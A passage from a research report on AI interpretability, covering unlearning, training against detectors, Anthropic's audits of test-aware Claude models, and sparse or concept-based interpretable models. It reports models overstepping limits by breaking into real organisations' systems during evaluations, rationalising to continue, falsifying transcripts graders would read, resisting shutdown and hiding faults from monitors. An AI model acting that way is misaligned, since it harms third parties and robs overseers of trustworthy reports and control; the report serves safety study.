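Song and colleagues found that some unlearning did last. With the most thorough settings, 2.5% of the facts returned in models unlearned with a form of gradient ascent, and none returned in those unlearned with RMU. With weaker settings, 80% returned after gradient ascent and 70% after RMU. A developer therefore can't tell from the method alone whether the knowledge will stay removed, and needs to test the model by trying to bring it back. This matters even if no attacker can reach the weights, because the developer's own later training might restore the knowledge by accident.

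### Further fine-tuning and retraining

With fine-tuning, the developer doesn't have to choose which weights to change. Fine-tuning can work very well when the right behaviour is easy to demonstrate. For instance, OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore models with emergent misalignment.

But fine-tuning can also change answers that were already correct. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on single facts, it learned the new answer every time. For similar subjects, however, it rated the correct answer as more likely than the new one only 10% of the time, down from 83%. In Yang and colleagues' test of 1,000 edits, a form of fine-tuning was the most successful method, but only about 40% of its corrections still worked, and its scores for preserving unrelated answers fell to between 0.4% and 20%. These tests are harsher than normal practice, because developers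 usually mix corrections with ordinary examples to protect the model's other abilities.

Retraining means repeating the stage where the fault entered, using corrected data. This is relatively cheap if the fault came from fine-tuning data, but if it came from pretraining, the developer may have to pay to train the whole model again.

Filtering unwanted material out of the training data tends to be a longer-lasting repair than changing the trained model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing individual unwanted tokens from the pretraining text with RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a trained model. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and the gap grew with model size. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning aimed at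 restoring the missing knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi got a much weaker result from filtering whole documents. Their model with 1 billion weights caught up after only 100,000 tokens. The studies measured recovery differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but whether a model counts as "resistant" clearly depends on the test. Glarou and Jaggi then added a step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 steps of pretraining. With this change, the model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. It also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

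Retraining works only if the developer has identified the right data. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, most of the facts remained in the model after retraining without the sentences that seemed to be their source.

### Using internal signals during training

Developers can also use what they find inside a model to guide further training. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find one, they prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract its average activations when avoiding the trait from its average activations when showing it. They can then monitor whether the activations shift along this direction during fine-tuning, or look for training examples likely to cause such a shift.

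The researchers also use persona vectors to prevent a trait from developing, by steering the model *towards* the unwanted trait during training. If the training data would make a model more sycophantic, for example, steering supplies some of that sycophancy, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. When the researchers turn the steering off after training, the model is less sycophantic than it would otherwise have been. They found that this did less harm to general abilities than steering against the trait after training.

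A more direct approach is to penalise activity inside the model that is linked to the fault. Belinkov describes using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to isolate the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about making a virus, then fine-tuning the model to avoid activating those features. He reports that the resulting model was less risky and still useful. Internal activity can also serve as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. For example, a probe could detect signs that the model is making something up, and training would favour answers with fewer of those signs.

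Goodfire is trying to turn this kind of work into a product, Silico. The tool is supposed to let developers inspect a model and adjust its behaviour during training, with AI agents doing much of the work. The company says it has already used its techniques to reduce hallucinations. Developments Today's *Mechanistic interpretability is moving from research idea toward product category* points out that these claims still need validation in real development.

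### Losing the fault or hiding it

Training a model against a detector risks breaking the detector without correcting the fault. The penalty falls if the model loses the fault, but it also falls if the model represents the fault in a way that the detector can't read.

Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for whatever their Jacobian-lens audit detected. The strongest penalty improved the audit score from 0.67 to 0.55 (lower is better), but made the model worse at forgetting. After further training, 39% of the forgotten facts returned, compared with 28% in models trained without the penalty.

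The experiment used one detector and fictional facts, so it doesn't show that every internal signal will fail this way. Belinkov's example may be a success, but a model that passes safety tests could also have learned to represent the dangerous knowledge differently.

One response is to keep the detector out of training. Song and colleagues recommend using internal audits as independent checks unless researchers have shown that they also work as training targets. Developers then lose a training signal that might have helped. They also have to be careful when using audit scores to choose between models, because repeated selection can favour models that hide the fault, though more slowly than training against the detector would.

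Another approach is to train on one signal and check the result with a different kind of test. This worked in Song and colleagues' experiment, where the audit score fell but a second measure, based on transplanting activations between models, barely changed. The second measure correctly showed that the knowledge was still in the model, as did the relearning test.

A developer can also avoid rewarding the model for a low reading. Steering with a persona vector during training doesn't penalise the model for activating the direction, so training doesn't directly reward it for expressing the trait without activating that direction. If a probe supplies the reward, the developer could run it on a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the new model's answers. The new model then couldn't lower the probe's score by changing its own activations, though it could still learn to write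 answers that mislead the probe.

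## What has looking inside contributed to the release and investigation of real models?

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described white-box work in several of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Developers want to know before a release whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use, and after an incident why the model acted as it did. In both cases they already have the model's replies and written reasoning, so examining its internals is worth the trouble only if it adds something to these.

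### Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests

Evaluators at Anthropic and two outside groups found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often recognised when it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). This made its good test results hard to interpret.

One of Anthropic's tests had 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to misbehave for its own benefit, such as by deleting evidence of its misconduct while nobody was logging deletions. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of these prompts and Sonnet 4.5 on none. But on more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to find out how much of the improvement depended on the model identifying the scenarios as tests.

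They first compared the final model's SAE features with those of an earlier checkpoint. On tests for misbehaviour, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety had become stronger. A feature for harmful, "mystical" AI characters and one for attempts to make a model act like a misaligned AI had become weaker. The comparison suggested that the model had improved and had also become better at recognising tests.

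The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model, using only the scores that each gave to possible next tokens:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the new model gives a token a score of 3 and the old one gives it 1, the amplified score at α = 1 is 5. Amplified this way, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier in its replies. In one scenario, the ordinary model didn't mention a test but the amplified one did. The amplified model was also blunter and began some replies by offering the user a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this is what its training against sycophancy would produce if taken too far.

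For the main experiment, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent the model's recognition that it is being tested. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences between the activations on two prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and one describing an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction at every token, and adjusted the strength by trial and error until the model's behaviour changed but its text still made sense. The table shows the results of three tests.

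| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 normally mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Most left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. The highest rate was 8 to 9%, which was no higher than Sonnet 4's normal rate. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

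### How far to trust the 8%

Steering can damage a model, and a damaged model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. To check this, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and these caused no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that damage doesn't explain the effect of the chosen SAE features. It is weaker evidence for the directions made from pairs of prompts, because their strengths varied and the random features didn't match them.

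The top figure, 8%, is also the highest of 14 results. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, the highest would reach 8% about half the time by chance. The results are therefore better evidence that steering sometimes caused a little misbehaviour than that the model's hidden rate of misbehaviour is 8%.

In one example, Sonnet 4.5 without steering refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the testing direction, it deleted the files. This supports Anthropic's interpretation, because it suggests that the model's unstated recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without any written reasoning, which is unusual when a model misbehaves naturally, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have made it worse at reasoning.

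The researchers then looked for the effect without steering. They collected 1,000 replies from an earlier checkpoint because the final model produced too few replies that didn't mention a test. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Whatever the features represent, they explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on one attempt and badly on another.

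In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a stronger claim about this case, writing that Sonnet 4.5 was "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass" and that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic's results don't support so strong a conclusion. The company notes that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, with no plan to deceive anyone. It also found that the final model misbehaved less under steering than the earlier checkpoint, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

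### What the experiment changed

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The experiment somewhat reassured the company, since even the most effective steering didn't make the model behave worse than earlier models. It also gave the company a reason to build more realistic tests and to recommend white-box audits as a standard part of pre-release safety testing.

Developers could notice the original problem without reading activations, because the model kept writing that it was in a test. In a passage that the software developer Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5's tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes because the model often wrote that it recognised the scenarios. Anthropic assumed that Haiku also recognised them when it didn't write so, and didn't trust the results to represent how it would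 behave in real situations.

Outsiders could also argue from behaviour alone that Sonnet 4.5 had improved. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that its results were better even in situations that could easily occur in ordinary use, where the model could not tell it was being tested.

Neither approach shows what the model would do on the same prompt if it were less suspicious. Steering the model or rewriting the prompt to be more realistic can estimate this. Nanda, Smith and colleagues expect realistic prompts to become very hard to write as models improve, and consider this a good reason to work with the internals. They also point out that a direction from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as SAE features, despite the effort researchers had put into SAEs. The SAE comparison was still useful for finding what had changed during training, because nobody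 had to specify in advance which features to look for.

### White-box work in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's system card also reports a study of "deception by omission", in which researchers monitored the model's features in cases where it had left out concerning information. The card discusses how the model's internals conflate role-play with deception. An alarm based on a "deception" feature could therefore go off whenever a user asks the model to play a villain, and the developer would still have to read the text to find out what had happened.

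NLAs helped researchers find the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language. They also revealed more worrying behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, where NLA descriptions showed reasoning about a grader that the model had not written down. Someone reading only the model's text would have missed this reasoning, which is among the things developers most want to know about when they train a model with scored answers.

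As with suspicions of being tested, the developer would need another experiment to show that thoughts about a grader had affected what the model did. They could run the task again with the signs of grading removed and compare the results.

Other questions about the same model were easier to answer from outside. To test whether Claude models favour their own work when grading, Anthropic told them that Claude had written some of the transcripts they were rating. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the label changed that model's ratings by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Looking inside the model might have shown that it had noticed the label, but Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether the ratings changed.

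Anthropic reports that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations. The model also mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour, and the company treats it as a trend to watch.

### Why the cybersecurity incidents happened

Anthropic's investigations of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents were a harder test of these methods, because the behaviour had already caused real harm. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during three cybersecurity evaluations, and it later found a fourth case. The instructions in each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

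Anthropic first said that the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets, because their written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

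Most of the evidence for this change came from experiments that didn't look inside the models. The researchers ran several on Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour concerned them most:

- They showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the incident itself, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.
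- They replayed the moment before the model committed to a harmful plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often as before, in roughly 45% of the replays.
- They inserted a reminder of which systems were within the scope of the exercise. When this was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time.
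- They interrupted the replay to ask whether the model's actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged this 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan when the researchers told it unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, although in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Strong enough evidence could change its behaviour, but it explained weaker evidence away far too readily.

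### What the internal readings added

Anthropic used two white-box tools to check Mythos 5 for signs of uncertainty that didn't appear in its writing. The first, the template lens or T-lens, compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a particular word in a large collection of text. A close match with the average for "perhaps" suggests uncertainty, even if the model writes something else. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

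The second tool was an NLA. Anthropic found 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't raise that possibility.

These results fit the idea that the model had unstated doubts, but neither is strong evidence. The T-lens difference is small, and the lens gives only a score for each word. The NLA result is larger, but a description that calls a web page "real" may just mean that the page works. Anthropic considers the results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

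The company also applied the NLA to answers in which Mythos 5 insisted that its actions were harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising, for instance by "building a justification for continuing". The researchers counted an answer only if at least ten tokens had such descriptions in at least three of five readings. This rule reduces the risk of counting a single invented phrase, but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description could simply be a summary of its text.

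The researchers had a better comparison for an internal research model involved in another of the incidents. They asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers, it said that it wouldn't attack a real target but continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA showed signs of rationalisation in ten of these, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference would be expected if the NLA were detecting rationalisation, but it means little unless the control group is large. Even if signs appeared at the same rate of about 5% in the control group, a sample of 15 answers would contain none nearly half the time.

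The follow-up questions were more informative. When the researchers pointed out the bias, the internal model admitted it at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. The researchers then replayed the incident with an instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of the original target going down. Such an instruction may be a practical remedy, and using it doesn't require knowing what the model believed.

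Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its interpretability tools, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting what a model writes. The investigation had just found a model's written reasoning to be misleading, but researchers can check such writing by comparing it with what the model does, asking again in different words, and editing the evidence. They have fewer ways so far to catch an NLA's mistakes.

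### Finding the incidents and responding to them

Text searches found all four incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A later search started with 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. A search like this isn't possible with NLAs, because using them to read every token of even one long transcript is impractical.

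Internal readings could be more useful for monitoring a model that argues convincingly for the wrong conclusion. Anthropic tested new monitors that read written reasoning after a run. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument. A white-box monitor might avoid this mistake, but the incident doesn't show that it would have. The company's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably in tests without white-box monitoring.

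Anthropic had already announced changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, before it released the white-box results. It has tightened monitoring, secured its testing environments and set requirements for outside partners. It has also added to its pre-release tests an exercise in which a configuration error leaves no solution within the permitted scope. All of these measures would have been just as justified without the NLA descriptions.

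The investigation didn't find a single cause in training. Some transcripts from RL contained biased reasoning, but such reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that the training tasks directly rewarded it. Adding more alignment exercises to RL reduced it.

Another incident occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Here the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, as was normal for their tests at the time.

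### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had a comparable incident in July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used.

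The published reports describe no white-box work on the model. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR couldn't even send the main model new prompts, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't use the kind of follow-up questions and replays that Anthropic relied on most.

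The investigators also had reason to distrust the transcripts. The agents expected a grader to read the transcripts and had tried to find out how to edit or delete them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better falsifications. Recorded activations would have given the investigators evidence that didn't depend on the agents' descriptions of themselves.

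A simpler method would probably have been enough to prevent the break-in, though. OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, but the system wasn't running on those agents. Henry still thinks the case shows a need to read activations, but he accepts that the tools for such long and complicated episodes are immature.

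OpenAI studies the internals of its models. Its researchers found the "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o and the "provocative" feature behind two different faults. Those were research projects on models the company had deliberately trained or on faults it already knew about, rather than audits that informed a release. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

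At Google DeepMind, the clearest practical use of looking inside models is in probes that read Gemini's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These readings directly affect a product. Simpler methods have sometimes been enough to find out why a model behaved strangely. Nanda describes his team reading the RL training transcripts of Gemini 3 and finding "a lot of weird stuff". When the team investigated why a model resisted being shut down, one test was whether a small change to the prompt would stop the behaviour.

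### Why two teams changed direction

Experiences like these have led the DeepMind team to recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning, steering it or training a probe, and developing something more complicated only if these fail. Nanda, Smith and colleagues call this "method minimalism".

They came to this view partly through their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They found ways to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately, but couldn't say how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with ordinary linear probes.

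The team also gives several reasons to doubt that complete reverse-engineering is close. Superposition and self-repair remain obstacles. An AI agent calls tools and samples many tokens over a long task, so explaining how it chose a single token leaves most of its behaviour unexplained. The researchers want work that pays off within about ten years, and they give priority to results in the next two to five years because they think very powerful AI might well arrive in that period.

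They argue that an additional researcher would probably contribute more by working on a measurable safety problem than on the ambitious approach. They don't argue that everyone should abandon that approach, which they call "one bet among several", and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translating activations into text was proving easier. Some of these tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

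Demand from the rest of the company was another reason. People investigating incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the team has put considerable effort into finding out. The team also wants to find the causes of unwanted behaviour and to predict how training will affect future models. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, may soon learn less from what its models write.

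### The case for full understanding

Defenders of the older aim have never claimed it would be quick. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues argued that reverse-engineering a model "could potentially provide a more systematic approach to explaining current safety problems". They hoped it would also help identify new ones, "perhaps even anticipating the safety problems of powerful future models". Amodei has a more modest target, detecting most model problems by 2027, and writes that working out what models are thinking and how they operate seems "a task of overriding importance". He credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to "open the black box and understand all its pieces".

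The pragmatic approach has the most difficulty answering the argument about anticipating problems, because a measurable task has to resemble a problem somebody has already thought of. Before the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A researcher who understood how the model weighed evidence against its drive to finish a task might have predicted the failure without first thinking of that exercise.

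Nanda, Smith and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that researchers can optimise for a task until it no longer represents what they care about, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly admit to lying. They recommend that researchers keep checking the task against the larger goal and replace it when it no longer serves that goal. This still depends on someone noticing the mismatch, but the ambitious programme hasn't yet produced an explanation complete enough to remove that dependence.

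## Can large models be built so that they are readable from the start?

The inspection methods described so far start with a finished model. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, for example, to look for readable features in activations that nobody trained to be readable. Some researchers instead constrain the model during training so that its parts are easier to understand. The constraint can make the model less capable or more expensive, and they still have to check that the parts mean what they seem to.

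### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary network, each neuron can read from and add to every number in the running vector. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed nearly all of these connections. In the sparsest models they trained at OpenAI, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. They impose this as follows:

1. The optimiser makes its usual small change to the weights.
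2. In each table of weights, the training code keeps the largest ones, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share that it keeps starts at 100% and falls steadily to the target, usually over the first half of training.

The optimiser keeps calculating gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough.

The models learned to write Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, meaning a typical probability of 86% for the right token, while the rest of the model was held at its average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

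The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. The sign of the copied signal determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

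The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence for their explanation than a tidy diagram, because it was about the whole model on new inputs.

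Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. If that held at the size of the larger Olmo 3 model, its main pretraining run would cost between $130 million and $6 billion. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. Better software would help, but the team doesn't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. The team also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

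In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

### How much of a sparse model can people read?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's main results but finds evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the models compute. The search for a circuit favours any set of parts that can do the task when everything else is fixed at its average value, but the whole model may do the task differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which sets the supposedly irrelevant parts to values they take on other text instead of to their averages. Removing only the circuit does badly damage the whole model's performance on the task, which is evidence in the circuit's favour.

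In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. One weight, for instance, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed, and in another sparse model 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no simple explanation.

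An option that takes less compute is to limit how many neurons are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active for any token. Short descriptions of the model's neurons predicted with 87% accuracy whether they would be active, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss. The sparse model needed feed-forward layers eight times as wide to match the ordinary model's loss.

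The benefit may be smaller than these comparisons suggest, given the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found among an ordinary model's neurons.

### A model that passes through named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has worked at a much larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. It is a diffusion language model, which means it learns by filling in hidden tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

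To build a list of concepts, the team first had an AI model tag 44 million short passages. Software then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts covering subjects, tone and other properties. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text. In a blind test, people rated the automatically written concept names a better fit to the evidence than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5).

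Steerling's concept module sits between the last layer and the step that scores possible tokens. It replaces the final vector with a sum of three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*

- *k* is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1.
- *u* is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself.
- *r* is the remainder, which neither set of concepts captures.

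A token's score is the dot product of *h* with that token's list of weights, *w*, so it splits exactly into the same three parts:

score = *w*·*k* + *w*·*u* + *w*·*r*

Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 2.6, made up of 1.8 from the concept "sports", 0.7 from unnamed concepts and 0.1 from the remainder. Setting "sports" to zero in the module would lower the score to 0.8. The developer can calculate this without running the model again.

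During training, an extra loss compares the named concepts with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so the loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage, 1 − Π(1 − *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is its strength at token *t*. Strengths of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere give a probability of 0.75. Other losses train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss without duplicating them.

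### What Steerling's readability costs

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's weights. Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling's average score on seven benchmarks with the averages of ordinary models of similar size. The table shows these averages and the scores on two of the seven benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Model, before instruction training | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
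|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much training computation as Steerling, which accounts for part of the gap. They also learned from different data. To measure how much of the gap comes from the concepts, the comparison would need an ordinary 8-billion-weight model trained on Steerling's data with the same computation, and it doesn't include one.

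The team did train matched pairs of much smaller models, with and without the concept module, and concludes that readability imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. The fitted curves give reason to doubt this. For models that write from left to right, they imply that unlimited size and data would bring the loss down to 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it, and it's hard to believe that the constraint would help that much. Madsen and colleagues point out that the concept module made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, which made them unusually inefficient and probably exaggerated how fast the concept models improve.

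Some of the model's ability also depends on the remainder, *r*, which nobody can read. When the researchers removed *r* so that every prediction had to go through concepts, the model became so much worse that they decided to keep *r*.

### What happens when a developer edits a concept

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the researchers add its direction to the running vector at several layers before the module. They tested this on 72 random concepts after the main pretraining run, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for how strongly the concept appeared and 0.97 for the quality of the text, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for describing the concept in the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers steered.

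They then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The effect was considerably stronger than the earlier prompt's, but the text was still much worse.

Removing a concept also had side effects. When the researchers subtracted the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing" from the token scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. They now subtract a concept's contribution only from the scores it raises.

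### Generative interpretability

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues that one readable layer is not enough. Yang is concerned with AI agents whose actions can't be undone. An explanation given after an agent has sent a payment is too late to prevent a mistake.

Under Yang's definition, a model has generative interpretability if the computation of each output passes through several intermediate values that meet two conditions:

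- People can understand the values without using another tool to work out what they mean.
- Later steps depend on the values, so changing one changes the output in a way that fits its meaning.

Yang calls these values "checkpoints", but they are not saved copies of the weights. In one example, a customer-service agent has a readable value for the size of a refund. If the value is $500 for a $50 item, the company can correct it before the agent pays.

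Neither OpenAI's sparse models nor Steerling would qualify. OpenAI's researchers had to work out what the neurons meant after training, and Steerling has only one layer of named concepts. A model's written reasoning doesn't qualify either, because Yang counts it as output and it may not reflect the computation behind it.

Yang doesn't ask for every part to be readable, because giving each dimension a single meaning would let the model represent far fewer concepts. This argument depends on the disputed superposition hypothesis.

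The proposed solution combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. For example, an older system called NLProlog answers questions through a series of named logical steps, using a neural network to determine which words are similar enough to match. Extending this to everything a chatbot discusses would require an enormous set of symbols. The Cyc project began building a general system of this kind in the 1980s but has paused in recent years. Yang hopes to merge existing collections of symbols automatically but has not trained a model, so nobody has measured the design's drawbacks.

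### The main objections

The most obvious objection is that these models are small. Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, which would cost between $90,000 and $420,000 at Denain and Wu's prices. The most expensive training runs cost hundreds or possibly thousands of times as much. OpenAI's sparse models are far smaller than Steerling. In a comment on leogao's post announcing them (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could be extended to larger circuits, such as those for a model's goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

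Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and learn from them which kinds of circuit to look for in ordinary models. They could also train a sparse model to match an ordinary one on a single important subject, such as deception. They don't propose to train frontier models to be sparse. In an early experiment, they linked a small sparse model to an ordinary one with learned translations between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other type.

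A second objection is that a concept can carry information its name doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept whose strength also carries information about gender. The label would then be incomplete, even though the arithmetic would still be exact. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's concept strengths with the correct labels during training, which left less room for other information. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Their measure of that overlap fell to 1.55 before instruction training, then rose to 2.86 afterwards. The measure only compares named concepts with unnamed ones, so it wouldn't detect information about gender within "sports".

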